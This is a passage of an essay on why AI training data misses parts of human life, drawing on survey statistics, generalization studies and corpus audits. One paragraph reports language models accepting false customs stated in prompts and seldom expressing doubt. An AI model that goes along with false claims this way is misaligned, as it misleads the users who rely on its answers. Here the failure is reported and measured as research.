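| Fraction recorded | Records | Error | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 million | 2.5 points | about 400 |
| 2% | 4.6 million | 1.75 points | about 816 |
| 10% | 23 million | 0.75 points | about 4,444 |

More data slowly reduces the error if the correlation stays at 0.005, but that requires the new replies to be less skewed than the old ones. If the pollsters get them through the same channel, Trump's supporters again send 47.5 per cent of them. The error remains 2.5 points, and 23 million replies are still only as accurate as about 400 randomly sampled ones. The correlation in the identity rises to about 0.017, which cancels the gain from the larger fraction. A developer who crawls more websites of the same kinds is in a similar position, but transcribing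 village radio programmes might reduce the correlation.

The usual margin of error does not account for any of this. It is less than a tenth of a percentage point for 2.3 million replies and about 5 points for a random sample of 400. Meng calls this the *big data paradox*: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Large datasets can still be better when they are nearly complete. Meng compares administrative records that cover 80 per cent of a population with a random survey of 1 per cent, of whom 60 per cent reply. The records give the smaller error unless their correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's.

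Calculating the correlation requires an outside benchmark, such as an election result, because the sample contains only people who were recorded. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, used the 2024 result to check a survey of 60,000 Americans whose organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. The correlation for Trump's voters was −0.0030, close to the −0.0045 in 2016. The survey's state samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, yet each was only as accurate as a random sample of 12 to 22. When Chooi used the 2016 correlation to correct the 2024 figures, the typical error across states fell from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had changed little in eight years, which nobody could have confirmed before the election.

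### The vaccine surveys

In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine gave US surveys an unusually good benchmark. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with that count. Carnegie Mellon University ran one through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos collected about 1,000 per round.

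Harvard Gazette's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to ‘big data paradox’* reports that by May the Facebook survey put vaccination at 70 per cent, 17 points above the CDC's figure of 53. Household Pulse was 14 points too high and Axios–Ipsos 4.2. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were equivalent to fewer than 10 random ones. Household Pulse had lost more than 99 per cent of its effective sample size by May.

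Part of the error in the Facebook survey looks repairable, because its organisers weighted for age and gender but not for education or race. Even after weighting, people in the lowest education category made up only 21 per cent of the sample, compared with 39 per cent of adults, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. But Household Pulse weighted for education and race, and its vaccination estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Within those categories, people who replied evidently differed from those who did not. Politics and rural residence may explain some of this, and neither survey weighted for them.

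Recruitment made more difference. Bradley and colleagues took one round of the Axios–Ipsos poll and reweighted it using only age and gender, as the Facebook survey did. The reweighted poll overestimated uptake by 2 points, while the Facebook survey overestimated it by 11 in the same period. Ipsos had recruited by post and given tablets to people without internet access. Only 21 of these people were in that round, but leaving them out raised the estimate by half a point. They were useful because the other channels could not reach people like them.

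### What the records establish without assumptions

Weighting requires an assumption about the people who are missing. The economist Charles Manski asked what researchers can conclude without one. Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that when answers are missing, researchers usually can't determine an exact figure but can still determine a range.

Suppose researchers have recorded 70 per cent of carers, and 40 per cent of those report feeling lonely. The recorded carers who are lonely make up 0.7 × 0.4, or 28 per cent, of all carers. Among the unrecorded 30 per cent, anywhere from none to all could be lonely, so the true share lies between 28 and 58 per cent. The range is 30 points wide because 30 per cent of carers are unrecorded. If the 40 per cent was an estimate, more records from the same 70 per cent of carers would make it more precise, but the range would stay 30 points wide. Having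 a language model write thousands more accounts in the style of the recorded ones would not narrow it either.

For real polls the range is very wide. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a *New York Times* poll whose callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 responses. The usual method gave Trump 54.4 per cent of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. With no assumption about the people who did not respond, the result was 50.1 per cent, plus or minus 49.3 points.

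Hardly anyone would publish that figure, since pollsters know something about the people who don't respond. Dominitz and Manski agree, and show how much different assumptions reduce the margin. If Trump's support among non-respondents was between 30 and 70 per cent, the margin falls to 19.7 points. If it was no higher than among respondents and at most 10 points lower, the margin is 5.1 points. Most of the published poll's apparent precision therefore came from assuming that the people who responded were like those who didn't.

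More data from people whom researchers already reach cannot narrow Manski's range below a floor like the one the limit account predicts. Reaching half of the unrecorded carers would narrow the range to 15 points, and reaching all of them would narrow it to zero. The floor is permanent only if some people, or some parts of their lives, cannot be recorded at all.

### Counting moments instead of people

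The calculations so far treat each person as either recorded or not, but the daughter who nursed her father was recorded during some hours and not others. Meng's identity applies to any kind of unit, so a researcher can treat each hour of each carer's life as a unit and ask what fraction of those hours left a record.

Suppose the daughter is awake for 16 hours a day and leaves some record, such as a text message or a recorded call, of 48 minutes, or 5 per cent, of that time. If she was calm for 40 per cent of the recorded time, then by Manski's reasoning she was calm for between 2 and 97 per cent of her waking time. Recruiting a thousand carers with the same habits, or even every carer in India, would not narrow the range for the group, because 95 per cent of their waking time would still be unrecorded. Nobody types while holding a parent halfway between bed and chair, so those moments have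 no chance of being recorded as they happen, and giving more weight to messages sent that evening cannot replace the missing records.

Unrecorded hours matter more when they differ from recorded ones, and studies that ask people to report events on their phones as they happen suggest that they often do. In *Occurrence of and Reasons for “Missing Events” in Mobile Dietary Assessments*, 28 of 35 participants said they had failed to record at least one meal or snack, most often because they were doing something else. Participants in *An ecological momentary music intervention for the reduction of acute stress* skipped reports of stressful events because they were hurrying, driving, taking an exam or having an important conversation. Sometimes the cause of the stress was also the reason for the missing report, a pattern statisticians call missing not at random. Adolescents in *In the moment,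 out of reach?* mostly missed prompts when they were asleep, at school or at work.

Not every study finds such a pattern. In *Momentary Physical Activity Co-Occurs with Healthy and Unhealthy Dietary Intake*, African American college freshmen answered 85 per cent of their prompts, and the likelihood of missing one did not differ by time of day, day of the week or how much they had just walked. But the researchers could compare missed and answered prompts only on information they had from other sources, which did not include how the students felt at the time.

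People can also describe a moment afterwards. In the stress study, participants reported 14 events only when asked at bedtime and another 12 only at the time. Asking twice recovered events that either method alone would have missed, as the sampling account would predict. But a bedtime report records what someone remembers, which may differ from what they felt during the exam.

### What these results leave open about models

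Meng's identity concerns one average at a time, and a dataset that is poor for one purpose can be good for another. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the Facebook survey, which they had designed to detect local trends, against an early version of the vaccine study. They calculated that a random national sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did in its worst period. In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) found that a typical week of the survey estimated the overall US rate only as accurately as 15 random responses would. It estimated the change from one week to the next as accurately as about 10,000 random responses, because a bias that is the same in both weeks cancels out when one figure is subtracted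 from the other. But 10,000 was only about 4 per cent of the responses collected, and Bradley and colleagues note that the survey also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising.

The identity does apply directly to a model's average score. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates human graders seeing mostly the conversations that users complained about. The researchers graded 5 per cent of responses, and were about twice as likely to select a response if the user had rejected it. The resulting correlation was 0.029, which is enough to shift a yes/no score near 50 per cent by about 6 percentage points. Grading the remaining conversations with software did not remove the bias, because the researchers still had to correct the software's grades using the skewed sample.

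Learning differs from estimating an average, because a language model does not answer every question with the average of its training data. If the context makes clear that the speaker is a Telugu-speaking carer, the small share of such carers in the data need not distort the answer, provided the model has learned the right pattern for that context, perhaps from related cases. Meng described predictions about individuals as the harder problem and left them to a later paper. Manski's widest range assumes no knowledge of the unrecorded people, but a model may have learned something relevant about them from other sources.

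Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, tested this on a 2017 survey of German voters. They fine-tuned small Llama 3 models on answers from only students or only residents of one eastern state, then asked them to predict how a cross-section of all respondents had voted. The versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters generally did better than standard statistical methods trained on the same answers. Reweighting helped the standard methods in some cases, but not enough to match the fine-tuned models. When the researchers used only the answers of unemployed people, who were 2 per cent of respondents, the fine-tuned models lost their advantage, and GPT-4o, which had no training on the survey, did best. All the language models tested date from 2024.

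The experiment shows that a skewed sample does not always produce equally skewed predictions. But German elections are thoroughly documented, and the models' pretraining data probably included reports of the 2017 result. The models would not have this advantage with unrecorded experience. Using a model to predict how unrecorded carers feel means assuming that patterns from recorded people also hold for them. That may well be correct, but checking it requires at least a few records from the carers who were left out.

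## The argument that general patterns make complete coverage unnecessary

People often understand strangers whose experiences they haven't shared. A nurse who has never lost a parent may still comfort a woman whose father is dying, because the nurse has felt fear and exhaustion and has helped other families through similar weeks. If people can understand others after seeing only a small sample of human life, a language model trained on a very large sample might be able to as well. *Generalization* means handling cases that were not in the training data correctly by using patterns learned from cases that were. If models generalize well enough, many gaps in the data may do little harm, and nobody would need to fill them.

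### A missing shade and a glimpse through a door

The philosopher David Hume described an exception to his own theory in *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He held that every simple idea copies an earlier sensation, so a person who has never tasted a pineapple cannot form a just idea of its taste. But he imagined a man who has seen every colour except one shade of blue. If someone lays out all the other blues from darkest to lightest, the man will notice a wider step where the shade is missing. Hume expected most readers to agree that the man could imagine the missing shade without ever having seen it. He thought the case too unusual to justify changing his theory.

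The missing shade of blue has neighbours on both sides. If someone numbers the blues by lightness and number 5 is missing, numbers 4 and 6 nearly determine what it looks like. The taste of pineapple has no such neighbours, so someone who knows other fruit can guess that it is sweet and sharp, but not what is peculiar to it. Jackson's Mary, who had seen no colours before she left her room, was missing something more like the taste of pineapple than the shade of blue.

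Novelists fill larger gaps in direct experience. The Victorian novelist Walter Besant advised writers to keep to their own experience, so that a young woman from a quiet village should not describe garrison life. Henry James replied in *The Art of Fiction* (1884) with the example of an English novelist who had been praised for her portrait of young French Protestants. She had observed them directly only once, when she passed an open door in Paris and saw a few sitting round a table after a meal. But she already knew what youth and Protestantism were, and had seen what it was to be French, so she could combine the three. James called this the power "to guess the unseen from the seen". He does not mention whether any of the praise came from French Protestants, the readers best able to notice a mistake.

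### The case for language models

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, make a version of this argument for AI. They observe that a vocabulary is a stock of ready-made abstractions. Few people could invent number words, but almost everyone learns them easily, and people without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities even when they live among others who count. Generations of speakers built up this stock, so anyone who learns a language also learns which distinctions those speakers found useful. A language model has to predict text on all kinds of subjects, and the most effective way to reduce its errors is to learn the patterns in the world that led people to write what they did. Lupyan and colleagues conclude that a powerful enough learner exposed to language acquires a compressed model of the world as humans see it.

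If this argument is right, a model does not need a record of every carer, because the language already reflects what carers have in common. The argument is weaker where the language lacks a word for an experience, as English did before women at Cornell settled on the term "sexual harassment".

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for the argument. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B, a model trained only to predict text, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. It produced the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89.5 per cent with 24. The researchers then examined the lists of numbers that represented each concept inside the model. Using the distances between these lists, they sorted objects into the categories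 people use with 90.6 per cent accuracy. They also used the lists to predict how people rate things on particular scales, such as animals by speed, with a correlation above 0.5 in 48 of 52 tests.

The match was poorer when people had looked at three pictures and chosen the odd one out. The model's representations predicted 52.4 per cent of these choices. Guessing would get 33 per cent right, and because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable score was about 68 per cent. The worst errors were on choices where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar division across about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, and research with blind people helps to explain it.

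Human-like structure can emerge from text prediction alone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tested 66 other open models, all from before 2026, and the ones that performed better had more similar structures. Most of the objects in these tests, however, were things people write about constantly. The results show that a model can find the shared structure, but not how well that structure predicts cases nobody recorded.

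### How 41 numbers can describe millions of people

Suppose a researcher describes carers by ten traits, such as first language, age group and relation to the patient, and allows five values for each. That gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible combinations, and no survey could cover them all.

The researcher may not need data on every kind of carer. Suppose the aim is to predict how exhausted each kind is, and changing the value of one trait shifts exhaustion by the same amount whatever the other traits are. If one value of each trait is the reference, the prediction needs one number for a carer with all ten reference values, plus one for each of the four other values of each trait, which makes 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 parameters. In principle, 41 carers would be enough to estimate them: one with every reference value, and 40 who each differ from her in a single trait. Real people vary, so in practice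 the researcher would need many more, but still far fewer than 9.8 million.

In an invented example, Hindi-speaking wives who nurse their husbands average 4 on a ten-point scale of exhaustion, Hindi-speaking daughters who nurse a parent average 6, and Telugu-speaking wives average 5. If language and family role act independently, Telugu-speaking daughters should average 5 + 6 − 4 = 7, although the researcher has no data on them. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) applies the same arithmetic to Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water, where three of the four pairings are enough to predict the fourth. More generally, each combination can be written as a row of zeros and ones that marks which value of each trait it has. A new combination can be predicted if its row is a weighted sum of the observed rows, with weights that add up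 to one. In the exhaustion example, the weights are 1, 1 and −1.

The effect of one trait often depends on another. If speaking Telugu makes more difference to daughters than to wives, the researcher needs a parameter for that pair of values. Ten traits form 45 pairs, and each pair adds 4 × 4 = 16 parameters, so the total rises to 41 + 720 = 761. This is still less than a hundredth of one per cent of the number of combinations. Adding effects specific to combinations of three traits brings the total to 8,441. If every combination of all ten traits can have its own effect, the researcher needs 9,765,625 parameters, as many as there are combinations.

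### Two ways the calculation fails

The calculation can't help with a value that nobody has observed. If the data contain no Telugu speakers, the parameter for Telugu can't be estimated from the records of other carers. One missing value out of the fifty affects a fifth of all combinations, or nearly two million. Hume's example suggests an exception for traits whose values have an order. A researcher with data on carers in their forties and sixties can make a reasonable guess about those in their fifties, but first languages have no such order.

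The argument also fails when an effect appears only when certain factors are combined and the data do not include that combination. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described such a case in 1989, in the article that introduced the term *intersectionality*. Five Black women had sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and those it hired after 1970 all lost their jobs when it laid off the newest workers first. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women before 1964, all of them white. It recommended that the plaintiffs join their race claim to another case, and would not consider the race and sex claims together.

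In effect, the court reasoned as if race and sex acted independently. If a company hires half of the qualified applicants in each of three groups, white men, white women and Black men, that assumption predicts that it also hires half of the qualified Black women, but the true figure could be zero. Crenshaw wrote that Black women's experience of discrimination sometimes resembles white women's, sometimes Black men's, sometimes the sum of the two, and sometimes neither. Only data on Black women can show which applies in a given case.

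Intersectionality is therefore an objection to relying on generalization, but it is compatible with the sampling account, since counting the Black women General Motors hired would have exposed the problem. It increases the amount of data a developer needs. If any combination of the ten traits could have effects of its own, a dataset of a million people would contain no examples of at least 90 per cent of the combinations.

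### Tests with unseen sizes and pairings

Researchers can test whether a model handles an unseen case only if they know exactly what it has seen, which is rarely possible with models trained on the web. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, avoided this problem by training small image generators from scratch on drawings of simple shapes. Their main model, DiT-S/2, has about 22 million parameters.

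One version of the model learned to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, in whole pixels. Asked for sizes in between, such as 12.5, which are the equivalent of Hume's missing shade, it was right 96.8 per cent of the time. On sizes outside the range, its accuracy fell to 51.5 per cent. It usually succeeded up to 24 pixels and failed from 27 pixels upwards. In a further experiment, the researchers increased the training set from 10,000 images to 80,000 without widening the range, and performance outside the range did not measurably improve.

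The researchers also withheld some pairings of colours and shapes from training, though every colour and every shape still appeared in it. When each shape had appeared in about two colours, accuracy on the unseen pairings was near 40 per cent. With four colours it was between 59 and 100 per cent, and with six or more it was 100 per cent. The total number of images was about the same throughout, so the improvement came from variety. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reached the same conclusion with other vision models. It also points out that LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, contains few or no examples of many plausible combinations of objects and attributes.

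Some pairings remained difficult. Models trained on three-quarters of the combinations of shape and number got the shape right in only 10 per cent of unseen cases and the number right in 46 per cent, partly because they drew objects touching and the scoring software counted these as one. When the researchers asked a model for a familiar shape in a position outside its training range, it put the shape in the wrong place and often drew the wrong shape as well, which one would not predict from the parameter count. Accuracy on shape fell from 100 per cent to 32 per cent.

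These models are tiny and their world is very simple. Sethi and colleagues also tried eight existing text-to-image models. None followed requests about size, and the best drew the right number of objects 58 per cent of the time. The researchers could not tell which requests resembled something in the training data.

### Transfer between cultures

For language models, a comparable test is to train them on some cultures and test them on others. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) built 9,261 situations from published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a guest in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the host should put it aside to open later. When the prompt named only the country, the share of free answers that fitted the documented custom was 58 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 63 per cent for Gemma-3-12B and 75 per cent for Qwen-3.5-27B.

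The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 67 of the countries and tested it on the other eight as well.

| Model | Gain on the 67 countries | Gain on the 8 unseen countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 4.5 points | 3.6 points |

More than half of the improvement carried over in every model. The eight countries were missing from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data probably included a good deal about them. The models may have learned customs that many countries share, or become better at using what they had learned in pretraining. Even after fine-tuning, no model scored above 79 per cent when the prompt gave only the country.

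A more general skill, correcting false claims, transferred almost completely. The untuned models often failed to correct a false custom stated in a prompt, such as that Indonesian hosts open presents at once. After the researchers added corrections of such claims to the fine-tuning data, the share of sound answers to these prompts about unseen countries rose from 17 to 86 per cent for Llama, from 16 to 88 for Gemma and from 47 to 93 for Qwen. Examples about any country can teach a model to check a claim against information it has already learned, but the information about what Indonesians do with presents has to come from records about Indonesia or places with the same custom.

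In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs*, Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 examples from one of 13 Arab countries would improve models' answers to multiple-choice questions about the others. The results depended heavily on the model. With one training method, Gemma-2 9B gained an average of 23 points and Qwen2.5 7B gained 18, while two models built for Arabic, ALLaM 7B and SILMA 9B, hardly changed. When the researchers put the examples in the prompt instead, ALLaM lost 15 points.

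Some of the large gains probably came from the models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, rather than from cultural transfer. Each question had three options, and Gemma-2 began at 35 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Examples from Indonesia and the United States could raise multiple-choice scores as much as Arab ones did. When the researchers instead measured the probability each model assigned to the correct ending of a sentence, no method raised the average by more than 4 points. All four models are now old by the standards of the field.

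Training a model to fit a culture better on average can also hide the differences within that culture. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that cultural fine-tuning improved the match with target groups by between 1.7 points for Gemma-2 and 11.9 for Mistral, but made the models' answers much less varied and moved them towards one dominant pattern. A model could therefore become less accurate about a particular Telugu-speaking carer even as it described the typical one better.

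### Facts that stay in one language

Transfer can fail even when the relevant information is in the training data. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed these into the training text of new bilingual models, and controlled how often each fact appeared in each language. They then fitted the equation

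accuracy in English = α + β₁ × (appearances in English) + β₂ × (appearances in the other language)

and did the same in the other direction. The ratio β₂/β₁ gives the value of one foreign appearance relative to a native one. If a model shared its knowledge perfectly between languages, the ratio would be 100 per cent.

In a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, the average ratio was 0.9 per cent, so a hundred appearances of a fact in one language were worth about one in the other. The ratio was 1.9 per cent for English and Russian, and a model with 7 billion parameters reached only 5.9 per cent. Bilingual training made the smaller model slightly better at predicting text in general, so the models apparently transferred general patterns between languages but mostly failed to transfer particular facts.

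To find out why, the researchers trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Transfer between the copies was indistinguishable from zero, even at 7 billion parameters. The copies did not differ in grammar or culture, so neither can explain the result. Replacing Arabic words with English ones from a dictionary before training raised transfer to as much as 12.6 per cent.

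Other studies have found somewhat more sharing, but not much. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model learned facts in English and then continued training on Persian text from which the researchers had removed mentions of the people and things those facts were about. It answered 39.9 per cent of the questions correctly in Persian, compared with a floor of 26.0. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) identified the cultural facts that a model knew in at least one language and counted how many it knew in every language tested. For open models the share was often near 5 per cent. GPT-4, now several generations old, did better.

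Gaber and colleagues used models far smaller than current commercial ones, and kept translations of the same document out of the training text, which removed one way for a model to connect two languages. Larger models with more varied data may share more between languages. But the experiment identifies a cause of gaps that neither the sampling account nor the limit account describes. People had recorded the facts and the developers had collected them, but the training method did not make them available where a user would need them. A Telugu leaflet on bedsores could be in a model's training data and contribute almost nothing to its answers in English.

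### When a wrong guess gives no warning

The argument from general patterns works for a missing case if each part of the case appears in the training data, the parts combine as they do elsewhere, and training has connected the records that share those parts. Much of the daughter's situation may meet these conditions. Bodies weaken in similar ways everywhere, so a model could learn a good deal about her father's breathing and skin from English records of home nursing. But her neighbours may expect something of a daughter at a deathbed that they would not expect of a son, or that people in the next state would not expect of anyone. If nobody has recorded that expectation, the model has no reliable way to infer it.

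It is often hard to tell which situation one is in. Hume's man could see a gap in the row of blues, but the 41-parameter formula produces an answer for all 9,765,625 combinations. The usual margin of error assumes that the traits act independently, so it does not widen for combinations where they interact. If the data include no Telugu speakers, a common statistical technique that pulls uncertain parameters towards zero will set the Telugu parameter to exactly zero. The formula will then give Telugu speakers the same predictions as the reference group, with no sign that those predictions are based on no data about them.

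Language models show something similar. When Arif and colleagues named no country, the models' answers fitted local custom 22 to 26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. Naming the United States changed the models' internal state less than naming any other country, which suggests that their default was already close to the United States.

The models also don't reliably express doubt when they are wrong. When the researchers put a false custom in the prompt, only 5 per cent of Llama's wrong answers expressed any doubt, compared with 8 per cent of Gemma's and 14 per cent of Qwen's. These figures measure how readily the models accept a false statement, and a model might hedge more often when it is guessing without a false statement in the prompt. The researchers note that larger or proprietary models may resist false claims better.

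Good performance on familiar cases doesn't guarantee good performance on unfamiliar ones either. Sethi and colleagues trained ten copies of a model to draw arrows at angles between 45 and 315 degrees, changing only the random numbers used in training. All ten were accurate within that range. Outside it, four stayed within 2 degrees on average, three were off by 8 to 15 degrees, and three were off by more than 30 degrees near the angle farthest from the training range. A developer who tested a model only inside the range could not have known which kind they had. Comparing all ten outside the range would have shown the developer that they disagreed, but the developer would have needed the correct answers for some of the missing angles to find out which were right.

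## What audits of training data count and what they cannot count

Researchers can search a model's training data to find out whether it contains a particular case or the model is only extrapolating, but the developers of most commercial models keep that data secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly assessment of large-model developers, gave them an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The developers disclosed the least about training data and computing power.

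Auditors therefore study *corpora* (large collections of text) that researchers have published. C4, Dolma, RedPajama and FineWeb consist mostly of English web pages. *FineWeb2* (2025) covers more than 1,000 languages, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) contains eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, mainly in English. Most of the web text in open corpora comes from Common Crawl, which many companies also use, so their private corpora probably have the same imbalances. But nobody outside a company can check what it has bought, transcribed or thrown away.

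### Shares by language

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 languages, probably the largest multilingual collection that anyone can download. English makes up 55 per cent of it, compared with 78 per cent of FineWeb and FineWeb2 combined. The amount of English is similar, at 16 trillion tokens in HPLT 3.0 and 17 trillion in the FineWeb collections, but HPLT 3.0 has 13 trillion tokens in other languages and the FineWeb collections have 4.9 trillion. Developers who looked harder for text in these other languages found more of it, as the sampling account predicts.

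These shares depend on what an auditor counts. W3Techs (2026) counts websites and put English at 49.7 per cent on 30 June 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.1 and German at 6.0. The shares also depend on how developers handle duplicates. Oepen and colleagues removed near-identical pages across the whole collection for most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, so pages repeated across crawls inflate the English share.

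The amount of text collected varies greatly among smaller languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), which describes the previous version of the corpus, lists 71 billion words of Dutch and 0.37 billion of Punjabi in the Gurmukhi script. The Indian state of Punjab, where most people use that script, has more inhabitants than the Netherlands.

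Token counts can also overstate how well a language is represented. In as many as 25 of the language collections in HPLT 3.0, many of them African, more than half of the documents come from biblical websites. A model can learn grammar and vocabulary from a translated Bible, but almost nothing about how the language's speakers live now. Sometimes the text is in the wrong language. Fluent speakers who inspected random samples found that most of the "Bosnian" documents were in Serbian and roughly a quarter of the "Asturian" ones were in another language, often Spanish.

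In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and measured how often each appeared in six open corpora. The average American share was 73 to 87 per cent for spelling and 61 to 75 per cent for vocabulary. They also used a broader measure, comparing short runs of words with their frequencies in American and British books, and found an American share of 72 to 80 per cent. In 21 public fine-tuning datasets, 76 per cent of the forms they found were American.

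Whether American English is over-represented depends on which English-speaking populations are counted. The United States has about five times as many people as the United Kingdom, so if only those two countries are counted, the expected American share is about 83 per cent. But schools, courts and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia also inherited British conventions, and counting English users there would lower the expected share.

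### Who is online and who writes

The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates in *Measuring digital development* (2025) that 2.2 billion people are offline. It found that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries. The share is 85 per cent in towns and cities and 58 per cent in rural areas, and 77 per cent among men and 71 per cent among women. Far fewer people had access when people wrote the older pages in web archives. According to the World Bank, the share of the world's population with access has risen from 16 per cent to over 70 per cent in two decades.

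Being online is also different from writing in public. The ITU counts a woman who sends her sister voice messages every day as an internet user, but her messages add nothing to a web corpus. Auditors would need to know who wrote the pages in the corpus, and most pages do not include that information.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2023, and used software to extract information about the sites' creators from those pages. Organisations ran three-quarters of the sites. Among individuals who stated a role, more than half had one in the arts, design, entertainment, sport or media. The software could link 6.5 million sites to a country, most often the United States or the United Kingdom.

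Lucy and colleagues did not try to measure race or gender, because few people state them on such pages and inferring them with software would often give wrong results. Their count of authors is the best available, but it covers only people and organisations with their own websites. It leaves out people who write only on other people's sites, such as forum members.

### What filters remove

Developers run web pages through filters that discard text judged toxic, badly written or in the wrong language. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, examined how such filtering affects African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which "he be driving" describes a habit. They searched 12 open corpora with a classifier developed on Twitter posts. The classifier identified the variety in 0.18 per cent of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered,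 and 0.007 per cent in the original RedPajama. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, the share was 0.0009 per cent.

Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents the classifier had picked out of C4. In the largest group, they found features of the variety in only 45 per cent, and the proportion was lower where the classifier was more confident. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought 51 per cent of the texts with the features were unlikely to have been written by native speakers. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the style.

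The effect of one filter is easy to calculate because C4 exists with and without it. C4's developers deleted every page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. This removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those the classifier had labelled as African American Language. The native speakers would not want a model to imitate some of the deleted pages. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, which score a whole text instead of matching single words, and found that 13 were still more likely to remove this variety than the English associated with white Americans.

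Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested the same list of sexual terms and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list caught 77 per cent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 per cent of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. A list of slurs caught a slightly larger share of the sentences that mentioned people who are not transgender. Because these percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, they do not show how many mentions of transgender people a developer would lose overall. Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those the filters flagged, although the researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the filters disagreed on them.

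Filters can also remove pages unevenly by subject and occupation. Lucy and colleagues simulated a filter that discards the 10% of pages least like Wikipedia. It removed a fifth of the pages from sites whose owners called themselves "momma", and a similar share from dental assistants. A widely used language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed English with another language, and in others the detector had apparently misclassified local names as foreign text. But the results did not always disadvantage people with less power. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, nearly every filter kept more pages by individuals than by organisations. A country's wealth made no significant difference.

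These losses fit the sampling account, because developers can loosen or replace a filter. But loosening a filter recovers only what the crawler collected. Most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested were less likely to remove transcripts of African American conversation than tweets or song lyrics, though few such transcripts are online.

### What every group leaves out

A corpus could have the right share of every language and group and still give a distorted picture of life. For their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme counted how often words and phrases appeared in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. People wrote "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They mentioned a person's eyes about 390 times as often as a person's spleen,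 though nearly everyone has both.

They explained the pattern with a rule of conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice. Speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so nobody mentions that a man has two legs. People also choose what will interest others, so they report deaths in a forest fire even when they were expected, and omit an unusual but trivial scratch on somebody's arm. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that photo captions seldom mention position or number for similar reasons.

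For road and air accidents, Gordon and Van Durme had official figures to compare with the text. The last column of this table shows the number of mentions divided by the number of crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

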